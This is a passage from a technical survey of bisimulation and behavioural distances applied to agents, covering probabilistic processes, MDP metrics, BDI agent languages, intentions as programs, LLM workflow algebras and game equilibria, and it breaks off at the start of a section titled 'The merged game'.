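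This kind of proof must track how a context changes the environment. Grabmayer and Murgia give the example of a + b and a, which are bisimilar in the environment a.b because both can only do a there and then stop. But in the context a.[ ], they become a.(a + b) and a.a, which are not bisimilar in a.b. The a in the context uses up the environment's a, so the agent in the gap is left with the environment b, where only a + b can act. Larsen's method determines the environment the agent in the gap will face and requires the equivalence to hold there.

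### Observing the agent and its environment together

Larsen's definition compares the two agents while holding the environment's step fixed. This requires control over the environment, or at least a record of what it did. Grabmayer and Murgia consider a scientist who has neither and sees only the system that results from joining an agent to its environment. The joined system can perform an action *a* when both the agent and the environment can, and the joint step is also labelled *a*. The scientist asks whether the two joined systems, one for each agent, are bisimilar.

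Agents that are bisimilar in Larsen's sense always pass this comparison. If the environment is deterministic, the two relations coincide, since the action already determines the environment's next state. Otherwise they can differ, as these couriers and this client show:

- the reliable courier, go.a, always has a parcel to deliver;
- the unreliable courier, go.a + go, may leave with nothing;
- the unreliable client, also go.a + go, may be out when the courier arrives.

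The reliable courier and the unreliable client together form the system go.a + go, since the delivery fails if the client is out. The unreliable courier and the same client form a system with four go transitions, one leading to a delivery and three to a stop. Bisimilarity ignores duplicate transitions, so this system is also equivalent to go.a + go. When no delivery takes place, the scientist can't tell whether the courier had no parcel or the client was out.

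Larsen's relation separates the couriers. The attacker chooses both the step after which the client is at home and the step where the unreliable courier leaves with nothing. The reliable courier can answer only by leaving with a parcel. The client then permits a delivery, which only the reliable courier can make.

Larsen's theorem about environments also fails for joined systems. The unreliable client simulates a reliable one, go.a, who is always at home, so by the theorem it should distinguish any two systems that the reliable client does. But the two systems are equivalent when joined with the unreliable client, while joining them with the reliable client gives go.a and go.a + go, which are not bisimilar. Larsen had noticed this weakness and preferred the parameterised definition partly because of it. Grabmayer and Murgia leave open which ordering of environments would replace simulation.

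If we ask only that each joined system can simulate the other, the two approaches agree and the ordering by simulation holds again. To recover Larsen's full relation, Grabmayer and Murgia add the state that the environment reaches to the label of each joint step. For the couriers, the log then has to record whether the client was at home.

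## How are agents compared when they act at random?

The graph of the courier Q = go.a + go.b doesn't show how often the courier chooses each address. We have to add probabilities to the transitions to distinguish a courier who picks the first address 99 times in 100 from one who picks it half the time.

### Matching probabilities

In a reactive probabilistic transition system, an action leads from a state to a probability distribution over states. Each state has at most one distribution for each action, so once the environment has selected an action, only chance decides what happens next. This courier flips a fair coin on leaving the depot:

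Fair = go.(0.5 a ⊕ 0.5 b)

After go, Fair is in state a with probability 0.5 and in state b with probability 0.5.

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended bisimulation to such systems. Their definition uses an equivalence relation R, which divides the states into classes. R is a probabilistic bisimulation if every related pair s and t meets two conditions for each action x:

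- either both states can do x or neither can;
- if both can, then for every class C, s and t have the same total probability of reaching C by x.

Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation relates them. Only the total probability of reaching each class matters. For example, the courier go.(0.5 a ⊕ 0.25 b ⊕ 0.25 (b + b)) has three possible states after departure, but b and b + b belong to the same class, which has total probability 0.5. This courier is therefore bisimilar to Fair.

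Now take a courier with a slightly bent coin:

Biased = go.(0.51 a ⊕ 0.49 b)

The states a and b offer different actions, so they can't be in the same class. Fair reaches the class of a with probability 0.5 and Biased with probability 0.51, so the two are not bisimilar. A difference of one in a billion would have the same effect. This is a problem in practice because modellers usually estimate probabilities from data. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a small change in an estimate can make bisimilar states look different.

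### Measuring the difference

A behavioural distance replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number between 0 and 1. Defining it requires a distance between probability distributions, usually the Kantorovich distance. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists many other names for the Kantorovich distance, including the Wasserstein distance and the earth mover's distance.

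Suppose we have a distance d between states. We can turn distribution π into distribution π′ by moving probability between states. Moving an amount p from u to v adds p × d(u, v) to a total, and the Kantorovich distance K(d)(π, π′) is the smallest possible total.

The distance between states depends in turn on the distance between the distributions they lead to. As with bisimilarity, a fixed point resolves the circle. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, take the smallest function d that satisfies these rules:

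- If one state can do an action that the other can't, d(s, t) = 1.
- Otherwise, d(s, t) is the largest value of λ × K(d)(π, π′) over all actions x that the states can do, where π and π′ are the distributions that x leads to from s and t. If they can do nothing, it is 0.

The discount λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A value below 1 makes later differences count for less. Gebler and colleagues also allow several transitions with the same label. The attacker then picks one, and the defender answers with the transition whose distribution is closest.

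To compute the distance between Fair and Biased with λ = 0.9, we set every distance to 0 and then apply the rules repeatedly. The first round gives a and b distance 1, because they offer different actions. In the second round we compare the distributions after go. Turning Fair's distribution into Biased's means moving 0.01 of the probability from b to a, which are distance 1 apart, so the Kantorovich distance is 0.01. The distance between Fair and Biased is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and further rounds don't change it. After k rounds, the distances measure the differences that can appear within k steps.

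Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. Gebler and colleagues show a counterpart to the congruence property. For operators such as choice and parallel composition, the distance between two compound systems is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding parts. If an engineer replaces two components with substitutes at distance 0.009 each, the new system is at most 0.018 from the original. Operators that can start a component repeatedly allow larger distances, because a small difference then has many chances to appear.

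### How many trials does an observer need?

An observer who knows that a courier is either Fair or Biased can send it out n times and count deliveries at the first address. The natural rule is to answer "Biased" if the share is above 0.505, which is halfway between the two probabilities. With independent trials, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.5/√n. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the gap of 0.005 between each true probability and the threshold has to be about 1.645 standard deviations. This gives

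n ≈ (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.005)² ≈ 27,000.

To find out whether two unknown couriers differ at all, the observer needs about 65,000 trials of each, by a similar calculation. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 0.5 from 0.501 takes 100 times as many trials as telling 0.5 from 0.51. The trials must also be independent and start from the same state, so the calculation doesn't apply to a courier who learns from earlier deliveries or alternates between addresses.

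In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (2007), Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager studied an observer who records sequences of actions and applies statistical hypothesis tests to them. They proved that, for image-finite systems, this observer cannot distinguish two systems by finite tests exactly when the systems are trace distribution equivalent. This equivalence, due to Roberto Segala, is a probabilistic counterpart of trace equivalence.

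An observer who can copy the courier can learn more. Compare these two:

Early = go.(0.5 drive.a ⊕ 0.5 drive.b)

Late = go.drive.(0.5 a ⊕ 0.5 b)

Early flips the coin at the depot and Late flips it on the road. If the observer lets them run to the end, both deliver at each address half the time. The observer can tell them apart by making two copies of each agent after the action *go* and checking whether the first copy drives and delivers at the first address while the second copy drives and delivers at the second. Early never passes, because both of its copies are heading for the same address. Late's copies flip separate coins, so Late passes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

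Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, give an elementary proof that two states in a finite reactive system are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability. These tests can only try actions, make copies of the process, and report success. Without probabilities, tests that can copy the process and observe refusals only characterise ready simulation, so knowing the exact pass probabilities adds considerable power to distinguish states.

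The proof depends on repeating tests. If a state passes a test with probability p, then m copies of the state all pass it with probability pᵐ. Suppose s and t pass every test equally often, and let xᵢ be the difference between their probabilities of reaching class i after some action. Let pᵢ be the probability that states in class i pass some fixed test. Trying the action and then running m copies of the test gives the equation

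p₁ᵐx₁ + p₂ᵐx₂ + … + pₙᵐxₙ = 0

for every m. If the pᵢ are positive and all different, the first n of these equations force every xᵢ to be 0. Deng and Feng show how to build a test that gives different values to all the classes it doesn't score at 0, and they deal with the remaining classes by induction. They leave open whether the method works for systems that also have nondeterministic choices. The theorem is about exact probabilities, and a real observer would still have to estimate each one from many trials.

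### Small biases that never stop mattering

Fair and Biased each make one delivery. Suppose instead that they return to the depot after each delivery and flip the same coin again, for ever. Let D be the distance between the two new couriers without a discount, so λ = 1. With probability 0.99 we can match their deliveries, after which they are still D apart. With the remaining 0.01 they are in states that offer different actions. So D satisfies

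D = 0.99 × D + 0.01,

and the only solution is D = 1. If the bias is one in a billion, D is still 1, but if there is no bias at all the distance is 0.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, explain this jump with a game in which the score rises by one for every tail and falls by one for every head. With a fair coin, the score keeps swinging past every limit in both directions. With a coin biased towards tails, it eventually grows without bound. An observer who could watch for ever would therefore be certain to tell the coins apart. If each coin is tossed only until the first tail, the jump disappears, and a bias of 0.01 gives a distance of about 0.02.

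Discounting also removes the jump. With λ = 0.9, the couriers who never stop are about 0.045 apart, because differences far in the future hardly count. Discounting is reasonable for an engineer who cares about the next few deliveries, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether a small bias will eventually bankrupt the company.

Verification tools often merge bisimilar states to save time, and Fatmi and colleagues warn that this can be unsafe when the probabilities are estimates. They call two states robustly bisimilar if we can match their random moves so that both are certain to reach the same state eventually, after which their behaviour cannot differ. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) proved that if bisimilar states meet this condition, small enough errors in the probabilities produce only a small distance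 between them, and if they don't, arbitrarily small errors can produce a large one. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that checks whether the distance between any two states, bisimilar or not, can jump in this way.

### Tasks with rewards

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning commonly model tasks with random outcomes as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states, actions and, for each action in each state, a numerical reward and a probability distribution over next states. A discount γ below 1 makes later rewards worth less. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from state s.

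Bisimulation for MDPs uses Larsen and Skou's definition but also requires related states to give the same immediate reward for every action. Ferns and colleagues credit this version to Givan, Dean and Greig, who used it to shrink large MDPs by merging states.

Suppose a courier reaches either a customer who pays 1 on delivery or a customer who pays nothing. The courier is in a different state with each customer, but the only action in both states is to deliver, which ends the task. The two states are bisimilar if the definition ignores rewards, but not if it includes them.

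The objective is therefore part of the comparison, but only because the modeller wrote it into the MDP, not because anyone inferred it from what a courier did. An MDP also describes the task, not the agent who performs it. If two of its states are bisimilar, the same choices have the same consequences and earn the same rewards from both, whether or not any agent makes those choices. The definition takes the state as given, although many agents see only part of it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (Mahadevan, 2025) places MDPs and partially observed models in one general framework.

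Ferns and colleagues define a distance for MDPs as the smallest function d with

d(s, t) = maxₓ ( c_R |r(s, x) − r(t, x)| + c_T K(d)(P(s, x), P(t, x)) ).

Here r is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and x ranges over the actions. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to at most 1, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If c_T is at least γ, then

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

A natural choice is c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. The optimal values of s and t then differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

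Suppose γ = 0.9 and the courier reaches the paying customer with probability 0.5 from one depot and 0.51 from another. Leaving either depot earns nothing. The two customers are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 apart, so the depots are 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009 apart. By the bound, the depots' values differ by at most 0.0009/0.1 = 0.009. The actual values are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.459, which differ by exactly 0.009.

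The proof compares the equations for V* and d. The values of two states can differ because their immediate rewards differ or because the expected values of their next states differ. If V*, suitably scaled, differs between any two states by at most the distance between them, then its expected values under two distributions differ by at most the Kantorovich distance between those distributions. Each round of calculation therefore preserves the bound, so by induction it holds after every round, and hence in the limit.

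States with the same optimal value are not always bisimilar. Suppose turning left earns 1 in one state and nothing in another, while turning right does the opposite. Both states have the same optimal value, but they are not bisimilar, and a courier who made the same turn in both would earn nothing in one of them.

The bound can also be loose. If an engineer merges states that lie within ε of a chosen central state, the simplest bound from Ferns and colleagues guarantees that values change by at most 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1 this is 200ε, although no value in the MDP can exceed 10. They also derived a tighter bound and tested it on a five-by-five grid, where the bound followed the shape of the true error well but became looser as γ increased.

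### Random silent steps

Probabilities can also settle the question that the graph of Dither left open, whether an agent that may keep deliberating will ever deliver. Suppose that each silent step ends the deliberation with probability 0.5:

Ponder = τ.(0.5 Ponder ⊕ 0.5 a)

Ponder is still deliberating after n steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it delivers with probability 1 if it keeps moving and a client accepts the delivery.

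Branching bisimulation requires that the silent steps used in matching preserve an agent's options. Several researchers have extended it to systems with probabilities, but they disagree about whether an agent may match one step by combining several. *A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* (2026) illustrates this with an example, restated here with couriers. One courier, Menu, can leave in three ways, which lead to the first address with probability 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. Another, Mix, has two internal states. If it leaves from one, it reaches the first address with probability 0.9, and if it leaves from the other, with probability 0.5. Mix can move silently between the two states, or silently flip a fair coin to choose between them.

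Mix has no single departure with probability 0.7. But if it flips the silent coin and then leaves from whichever state it is in, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. This counts as a match under earlier definitions, and Menu and Mix are equivalent. The new definition rules it out by requiring that the silent steps lead only to states that are still equivalent to the attacker's starting state, and that each of those states can match the attacker's move with one transition of its own.

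The argument for the stricter rule is that in this model only individual states take actions, not mixtures of states. But the rule separates couriers whom an observer counting deliveries could not tell apart. It also separates Ponder from a, because a match may use only finitely many silent steps, and after any finite number Ponder may still be deliberating. The advantage is that the rooted version of the relation, which treats a silent first step more strictly, is a congruence for a full probabilistic version of CCS, including parallel composition and recursion. *A New Branching Bisimulation for Probabilistic Processes* states that the relation is finer than any earlier one that abstracts from silent steps, but does not claim that it is better for every purpose.

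### Judging a copy of a person

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI "personality clones", systems built to imitate a particular person. A judge interacts with the person and the copy and tries to tell which is which. The judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, and the copy's indiscernibility is 1 minus that advantage. If the judge is right half the time, the advantage is 0 and the copy scores 1. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the advantage is 0.5 and the copy scores 0.5. The score depends on the judge and the test protocol as well as the copy, since a spouse may notice differences that a stranger would miss.

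In Brunet's analogy, the judge acts as a context. Two systems are equivalent to depth k if no context can distinguish them within k exchanges, much as Milner originally compared processes for n steps at a time. Brunet suggests that behavioural distances would suit the problem better than a yes-or-no equivalence, because people and their copies both respond with some randomness.

The same randomness affects what counts as a good copy. A person asked the same question twice may give different answers, so a copy that gives a different answer from the original hasn't necessarily failed. Brunet argues that, over long periods, the copy should have the same policy as the person, meaning the same probability of each response given the history and the situation.

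Brunet calls the formal part of the proposal a "disciplined analogy" and leaves the version that uses distances to future work. Contextual equivalence and bisimulation coincide only under conditions that someone would have to check for each formal language. The number of exchanges doesn't fully measure a test, since a judge may learn different things from ten exchanges over six months than from ten thousand in a week. Brunet also knows of no study in which judges interacted with such a copy for weeks or months to see when they detected it.

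Measuring a person's policy is harder still, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state and ask again. The independent trials that separate Fair from Biased therefore aren't available. Brunet accepts that researchers would have to estimate the probabilities from a few repetitions and a model of the person, and says they should report the model's assumptions with any claim that the copy is faithful.

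## How have these equivalences been applied to agents with beliefs, plans and intentions?

BDI agents are programs that store their beliefs, desires (or goals) and intentions as separate data and use them to decide what to do next. Unlike a person's beliefs and plans, this data can be read directly. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that a person's plans are inputs to their further reasoning. One of the first BDI architectures, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), is still used in robotics.

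A BDI agent's mental state consists of everything that can change as the agent runs, such as its beliefs and the plans it has adopted. The operational semantics of a BDI language is a set of rules that specify how one mental state can turn into the next. Like the rules for the CCS operators, these rules generate a transition system, but its states are mental states. The equivalences from the earlier sections apply to this system once somebody decides which parts of a mental state an observer can see.

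### How an AgentSpeak(L) agent runs

Anand Rao published the BDI language AgentSpeak(L) in 1996. Its programmers write plan rules, each of which gives a goal, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a plan. A courier might have these two:

- to deliver, if the parcel is ready: load, !travel, hand over
- to travel, if the road is open: drive, park

The exclamation mark shows that travel is a subgoal, for which the courier still has to find a plan. Suppose the courier has just adopted the plan for delivering. It can then run as follows:

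1. It does load and updates its beliefs.
2. It reaches !travel and creates an event, a note that this subgoal needs a plan.
3. It finds the rule for travel, checks the condition against its beliefs, places the new plan on top of the old one and deletes the event.
4. It does drive and then park, updating its beliefs each time.
5. It removes the finished travel plan, along with the subgoal !travel in the plan below, and goes on to hand over.

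An intention in AgentSpeak(L) is a stack of unfinished plans like the one in step 3, where each plan serves a subgoal of the plan beneath it.

### Translating AgentSpeak(L) into 3APL

In *A Formal Embedding of AgentSpeak(L) in 3APL* (1998), Hindriks, de Boer and colleagues used bisimulation to compare AgentSpeak(L) with their own language, 3APL. A 3APL agent has no events or stacks. Each of its goals is a single expression that can combine actions, tests and subgoals in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel.

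The transitions in this comparison have no action labels, so Hindriks and colleagues define what is observable on the states. They choose the agent's belief base, the set of facts it currently believes. A step that leaves the belief base unchanged is internal and plays the role of a silent step. Write A ⇒ A′ if A can reach A′ by any number of internal steps and at most one step that changes its beliefs. A function tr from AgentSpeak(L) agents to 3APL agents is a translation bisimulation if every agent A meets three conditions:

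- for every step A → A′, tr(A) ⇒ tr(A′);
- for every step tr(A) → B′ there is an agent A′ with A ⇒ A′ and tr(A′) = B′;
- a fixed decoder recovers A's belief base from that of tr(A).

This is a weak bisimulation that pairs each agent with exactly one translation. It would show little about the languages by itself, because any reasonable programming language can simulate any other. Hindriks and colleagues therefore also require the translation to preserve the agent's structure, so that each construct of AgentSpeak(L) has a fixed counterpart in 3APL.

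Their proof has two stages. The first removes events by translating each one into the intention that gave rise to it. Step 2 of the courier's run then has no counterpart, because the states before and after it have the same translation. Finding a plan for travel takes two steps in the original and one in the translation, but none of these steps changes the courier's beliefs.

They then flatten each stack into a single sequence. Just before the courier drives, its stack has "drive, park" on top of "!travel, hand over", which becomes "drive, park, hand over". The subgoal !travel disappears because "drive, park" is already the plan for achieving it.

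So 3APL is at least as expressive as AgentSpeak(L). Hindriks and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly more expressive, because a 3APL rule can replace a whole plan that the agent has already adopted, while an AgentSpeak(L) rule can only supply a plan for a subgoal. They also conclude that events and stacks are bookkeeping, and that AgentSpeak(L) could be defined without them. Their theorem applies to a corrected version of AgentSpeak(L), because Rao's rules omitted the clean-up in step 5, among other things.

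### What the belief base leaves out

Unlike the customers in earlier sections, someone who can read an agent's belief base can see beliefs that the agent never acts on, but may miss some of its actions. Suppose the courier sounds its horn before driving off and does not record having done so. The horn leaves the belief base unchanged, so it counts as an internal step, and the courier is equivalent to one that never sounds its horn, even though people nearby could hear the difference. A programmer can avoid this by making the agent store a belief about every action it performs.

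The comparison also leaves out how an agent chooses among its intentions. Rao's definition included three functions for selecting intentions and plans, but Hindriks and colleagues leave selection to the interpreter, the program that runs the agent. Their transition system therefore contains every order in which the agent could proceed.

The order in which an interpreter carries out intentions can change what an agent does. Suppose a courier intends to check that a gate is open and then drive through it, and also intends to close the gate. An interpreter that finishes each intention before starting the next never sends the courier into a closed gate. One that alternates between them may check the gate, close it and then drive. Both interpreters follow the same transition system, so a correct translation can still behave differently if its interpreter makes different choices. Alechina and Logan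 address this for a related language, SimpleAPL, by writing separate axioms for different deliberation strategies and verifying an agent program under each.

Flattening the stacks also discards the agent's record of why it is doing something. Suppose two couriers have the same beliefs and rules, and each has "drive, ring the bell" left to do. One adopted this plan to deliver a parcel and the other to collect a payment. Their stacks differ but have the same translation, so the couriers are weakly bisimilar.

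Hindriks and colleagues recognised that the discarded record could be useful, because an agent whose plan failed could go back to the goal beneath it in the stack and try another plan. The first courier might then post the parcel while the second sent an invoice, so the two would no longer be bisimilar. AgentSpeak(L) had no rules for this kind of backtracking, and Hindriks and colleagues expected such rules to complicate the semantics considerably. In their version of the language, the record of a goal whose plan is already under way has no effect on behaviour. A later section discusses more generally whether bisimilar agents can have different goals.

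### Agents as observable sources

Outside observers often cannot read an agent's beliefs. *Specifying Agent Observable Behaviour* (Viroli and Omicini, 2002) considers how to specify such an agent for the people and programs that have to work with it. A black-box description lists the agent's possible interaction histories, which are the sequences of messages it can receive and send. Viroli and Omicini attribute this approach to process algebra but find it not entirely satisfactory for agents, whose responses depend on a changing state and on their own decisions. An agent may, for example, ignore a request. A white-box description, which covers everything inside the agent, may be too complicated, or impossible if the agent is an old system that nobody fully understands.

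They propose a grey-box description, which treats the agent as an observable source of knowledge and services. It models only the agent's core, the part that directly controls its interactions. The core has two components, one for the agent's status as far as it affects observable behaviour, and one for the interactions the agent is currently handling. The model leaves out the agent's deliberation, except where it changes the core.

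The core's LTS has two kinds of transition. In a reactive transition, an incoming message changes the core, and the agent may send messages in response. In a proactive transition, the hidden deliberation changes the core, and the agent may again send messages. In one of Viroli and Omicini's examples, an agent that collects information decides to issue a query, q, to another agent, g. The transition's label contains both this decision, issue(q, g), and the message sent to g. The model does not specify how the agent settled on q.

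An LTS can represent an agent that sometimes ignores requests by including a transition that receives a request and sends nothing. The grey box can also show which state of the core leads to which response, but its labels include the names of internal decisions. Two agents that send exactly the same messages can therefore fail to be bisimilar because their designers named these decisions differently. To compare the agents as their correspondents see them, we have to remove those names from the labels.

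### Executing a program in Agent Dynamic Logic

Agent Dynamic Logic (ADL), which Wayne Wobcke developed for PRS-like agents, has formulas about beliefs, actions, time and intentions. It builds on dynamic logic, in which [π]β means β holds after every way of completing the program π. ADL adds the formula do(π), which means the agent is executing π.

The truth of do(π) depends on the agent's program execution graph, whose nodes are situations and whose transitions are the actions the agent attempts. A coherent labelling assigns a program to each situation. The actions the program can start with must be exactly the actions that leave the situation, and each transition must lead to a situation labelled with what remains of the program after that action. If π has more than one step, do(π) holds in a situation when that situation, or a bisimilar one in another graph, is labelled π in some coherent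 labelling.

Programs in ADL are regular expressions, but the looping agents X = a.b.X and Y = a.b.a.b.Y from an earlier section show how this works. If an agent's graph has two situations, where action a leads from the first to the second and action b leads back, we can coherently label them X and b.X, so do(X) holds in the first situation. The graph has too few situations for the labels of Y, whose loop has four states. But if we make two copies of each situation, we get a bisimilar graph with a loop of four, which we can label Y, b.a.b.Y, a.b.Y and b.Y. So do(Y) also holds in the first situation.

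The general proof uses the same construction. Suppose π and π′ are bisimilar and some situation has the label π. We copy each situation in the graph once for every program that the bisimulation relates to its label. We connect two copies by an action if the original graph has that transition and the new programs allow it. The resulting graph is bisimilar to the original and has a situation labelled π′ where the original has one labelled π. So if do(π) holds, do(π′) also holds.

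Conversely, if two bisimilar situations both have labels, the labels are bisimilar programs. The proof relates two programs whenever they label bisimilar situations, then shows that this relation is a bisimulation. Suppose do(π) and do(ψ) hold in the same situation. Then the agent's graph is bisimilar to one graph in which the corresponding situation is labelled π and to another in which it is labelled ψ. These two graphs are bisimilar to each other, so π and ψ are bisimilar. An ADL agent therefore executes only one program at a time, if we count bisimilar programs as the same.

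ADL also allows for agents that fail. The program an agent executes consists of attempts, with branches for success and failure, and the intended execution keeps only the branches on which the attempts succeed. ADL defines intentions in terms of programs that the agent will successfully execute, so an agent that intends to execute one program also intends to execute every bisimilar one. The axioms of ADL can prove such consequences, at least for finite theories that state the agent's plans explicitly, because they include a complete set of equations for bisimilar regular expressions.

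### Do bisimilar plans express the same intention?

Treating intentions as programs avoids a difficulty in logics that treat them as propositions. If an agent intends whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt also intends the pain. A program for having a tooth filled is not bisimilar to a program for causing pain, so the rule about bisimilar programs does not imply that a patient who intends the first also intends the second. Rodenhäuser's *Intentions in Interaction* also treats intentions as programs that guide an agent towards an outcome.

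Bisimilarity also seems to be a better standard than identical programs or identical traces. If we required the programs to be identical, an agent that intended to execute X would not intend to execute Y, although the two loops never differ in what the agent does next. Requiring only the same traces would equate the couriers P and Q, even though intending to leave the depot and let the client choose an address is different from intending to leave with the address already settled.

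Bisimilarity distinguishes some plans that most people would treat as the same intention. ADL agents can test their beliefs, and such a test is an action in the program. The plans "drive" and "check whether the road is open, then drive whatever the answer" both always lead to driving, but they are not bisimilar because only the second begins with a check. Weak bisimilarity could ignore the check if we treated it as a silent step.

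A more serious problem is that an agent may not know that two programs are bisimilar. An engineer who intends to run one version of a program with a million states may not know that a second version is equivalent, and may even intend to avoid it. Under ADL, an agent that executes the first version nevertheless intends to run both. This is harmless if an "intention" only describes what the agent's program will do, as it does for someone verifying the program, but it attributes too much if an intention is meant to describe what a person has in mind.

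Plan revision causes another difficulty, because whether a revision rule applies depends on how the plan is written. A 3APL rule can specify that an agent with a certain plan and belief should replace that plan. The rule may match one of two bisimilar plans but not the other, and the two agents then act differently. Groote and Vaandrager's rule format prevents this problem by forbidding rules that mention a specific expression. To compare agents that revise their plans, we need a graph that includes the revisions. Two agents may not be bisimilar in that graph even though their current plans are bisimilar.

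This matters for Bratman's conception of intention, in which a plan shapes later reasoning as well as later action. Bisimilar programs prescribe the same actions at every point, including after a failure if the programs cover failures. They may still differ in how they divide the work into subgoals, and so in what an agent would reconsider if its circumstances changed. Bisimilarity can distinguish the plans on this basis only if the graph includes that reconsideration. Otherwise, ADL treats them as the same intention even when the difference would matter later.

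Bisimilarity also does not distinguish two separate plans from one combined plan. *Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (2026) describes a logic in which programs can run in parallel. It uses the expansion law from process algebra, which rewrites a parallel program as a choice among its possible first actions. Under this law, a courier with two separate intentions, to do a and to do b, is bisimilar to one with the single plan a.b + b.a (a then b, or b then a). Dropping one of two intentions may be easier than rewriting a combined plan, but the couriers' transition graphs do not show this difference.

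### An algebra for AI agent workflows

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Yong Wang, 2026) uses an equivalence that distinguishes acting in parallel from taking turns. The work concerns agents built on large language models, which many current systems organise into workflows. For example, one agent might search for flights while another checks a calendar.

Wang separates an intelligence phase, in which a user and a language model work out the workflow, from an execution phase, in which the agents carry it out. Many existing frameworks mix the two. Wang builds a process algebra for each phase. The first describes transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, using 20 kinds of operation, such as word embedding, multiplication and layer normalisation. The second describes how the agents in a workflow act and communicate.

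In both algebras, a transition can carry a set of simultaneous actions, which Wang calls a step. A step bisimulation is like a strong bisimulation, except that the defender must match the attacker's whole step. A workflow that runs search and check in parallel is not step bisimilar to one that runs them one after the other, in either order, because only the first can take the step {search, check}.

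The algebras build their terms from a process that does nothing, using prefix, choice and parallel composition. The algebra for workflows also has communication. Wang proves that step bisimilarity is a congruence for these terms, so step-bisimilar parts can replace each other in any workflow.

Wang describes the behaviour of a term in two ways, by combining the behaviours of its parts and by following the steps that the whole term can take, and shows by induction that the two descriptions always agree. Since step-bisimilar parts have the same behaviour, exchanging them cannot change the behaviour of the whole. The operators do not include recursion, so the result covers only workflows that end after finitely many steps, and not an agent that answers requests for ever.

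The result's usefulness to an engineer also depends on what the labels include. Two transformers can perform the same kinds of operation in the same order but give different answers because they multiply by different numbers. If the multiplication labels omit those numbers, both transformers have the same term and are therefore step bisimilar.

The congruence is proved for terms, so it applies to a deployed workflow only if the workflow's agents take the steps in the term and no others. This is easier to ensure if the workflow is fixed before execution, as Wang proposes. If a language model chooses the next tool during the run, the term has to include every choice the model could make, and an engineer has to inspect or test the running system to check whether it does.

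## Do bisimilar games give their players the same equilibria?

So far, an agent's environment has permitted some actions and blocked others, but has had no goals of its own. Game theory studies situations where several agents with goals share an environment, and what each should do depends on what the others will do. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player such that no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. To predict how a group of self-interested programs will behave, an engineer can look for the equilibria of their game.

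In *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2019) found that one game can have an equilibrium while a bisimilar game has none, if strategies are defined the way most computer scientists define them.

### Games as transition systems

A concurrent game structure is a transition system in which all the players act at the same time. It consists of:

- a set of players, numbered from 1 to n;
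- a set of states, including a starting state;
- for each player and state, a non-empty set of available actions;
- a function that gives the next state for each state and each combination of actions, one per player;
- a set of basic facts, such as p and q, and a record of which facts are true in each state.

The label on a transition is the combination of all the players' actions. For example, (a, b, a) means that players 1 and 3 do a while player 2 does b. The combination determines the next state, so the system is deterministic. A bisimulation between two games matches these labels as usual and also requires the same facts to be true in related states.

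A strategy is a deterministic policy, usually defined as a function from the sequence of states visited so far to the player's next action. Once every player has a strategy, the game can run in only one way.

Each player's goal is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite runs. Fφ means that φ is true at some point, and Gφ means that φ is always true. Players care only about whether they achieve their goals, so a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player who misses their goal could achieve it by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. The game's definition includes these goals, but the next section considers goals that are not written into the model.

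### A game with an equilibrium

The example has three players with these goals:

- Player 1 wants p to be true at some point: Fp.
- Player 2 wants q to be true at some point: Fq.
- Player 3 wants neither ever to be true: G¬(p ∨ q).

Players 1 and 2 can each do a or b. Player 3 can do a, b, a′ or b′. At most two rounds of the game matter, and both facts are false until the second round ends.

If players 1 and 2 choose the same letter in the first round, the game moves to a final state where p and q are false for ever. If they choose different letters, it moves to one of two states, Left or Right, as follows:

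| Players 1 and 2 choose | Player 3 does a or a′ | Player 3 does b or b′ |
|---|---|---|
| b and a | Left | Right |
| a and b | Right | Left |

The second round has the same rules in Left and Right. Player 3 tries to guess the letter that one of the other players is choosing. The actions a and b are guesses about player 1, and a′ and b′ are guesses about player 2. If the guess is right, p and q both stay false forever. A wrong guess about player 1 makes p true, and a wrong guess about player 2 makes q true.

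This game has an equilibrium in which all three players do a in the first round, so the game ends at once with p and q false. If the game reaches the second round, player 3 plans to do a′ in Left and b in Right. Players 1 and 2 can plan to do anything there.

Player 3 achieves their goal and has no reason to switch. If player 1 alone switches to b in the first round, the game moves to Left, where player 3 guesses about player 2. A wrong guess might benefit player 2, but p cannot become true, so player 1 gains nothing. If player 2 alone switches to b instead, the game moves to Right, where player 3 guesses about player 1. There q cannot become true, so player 2 gains nothing.

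### The merged game

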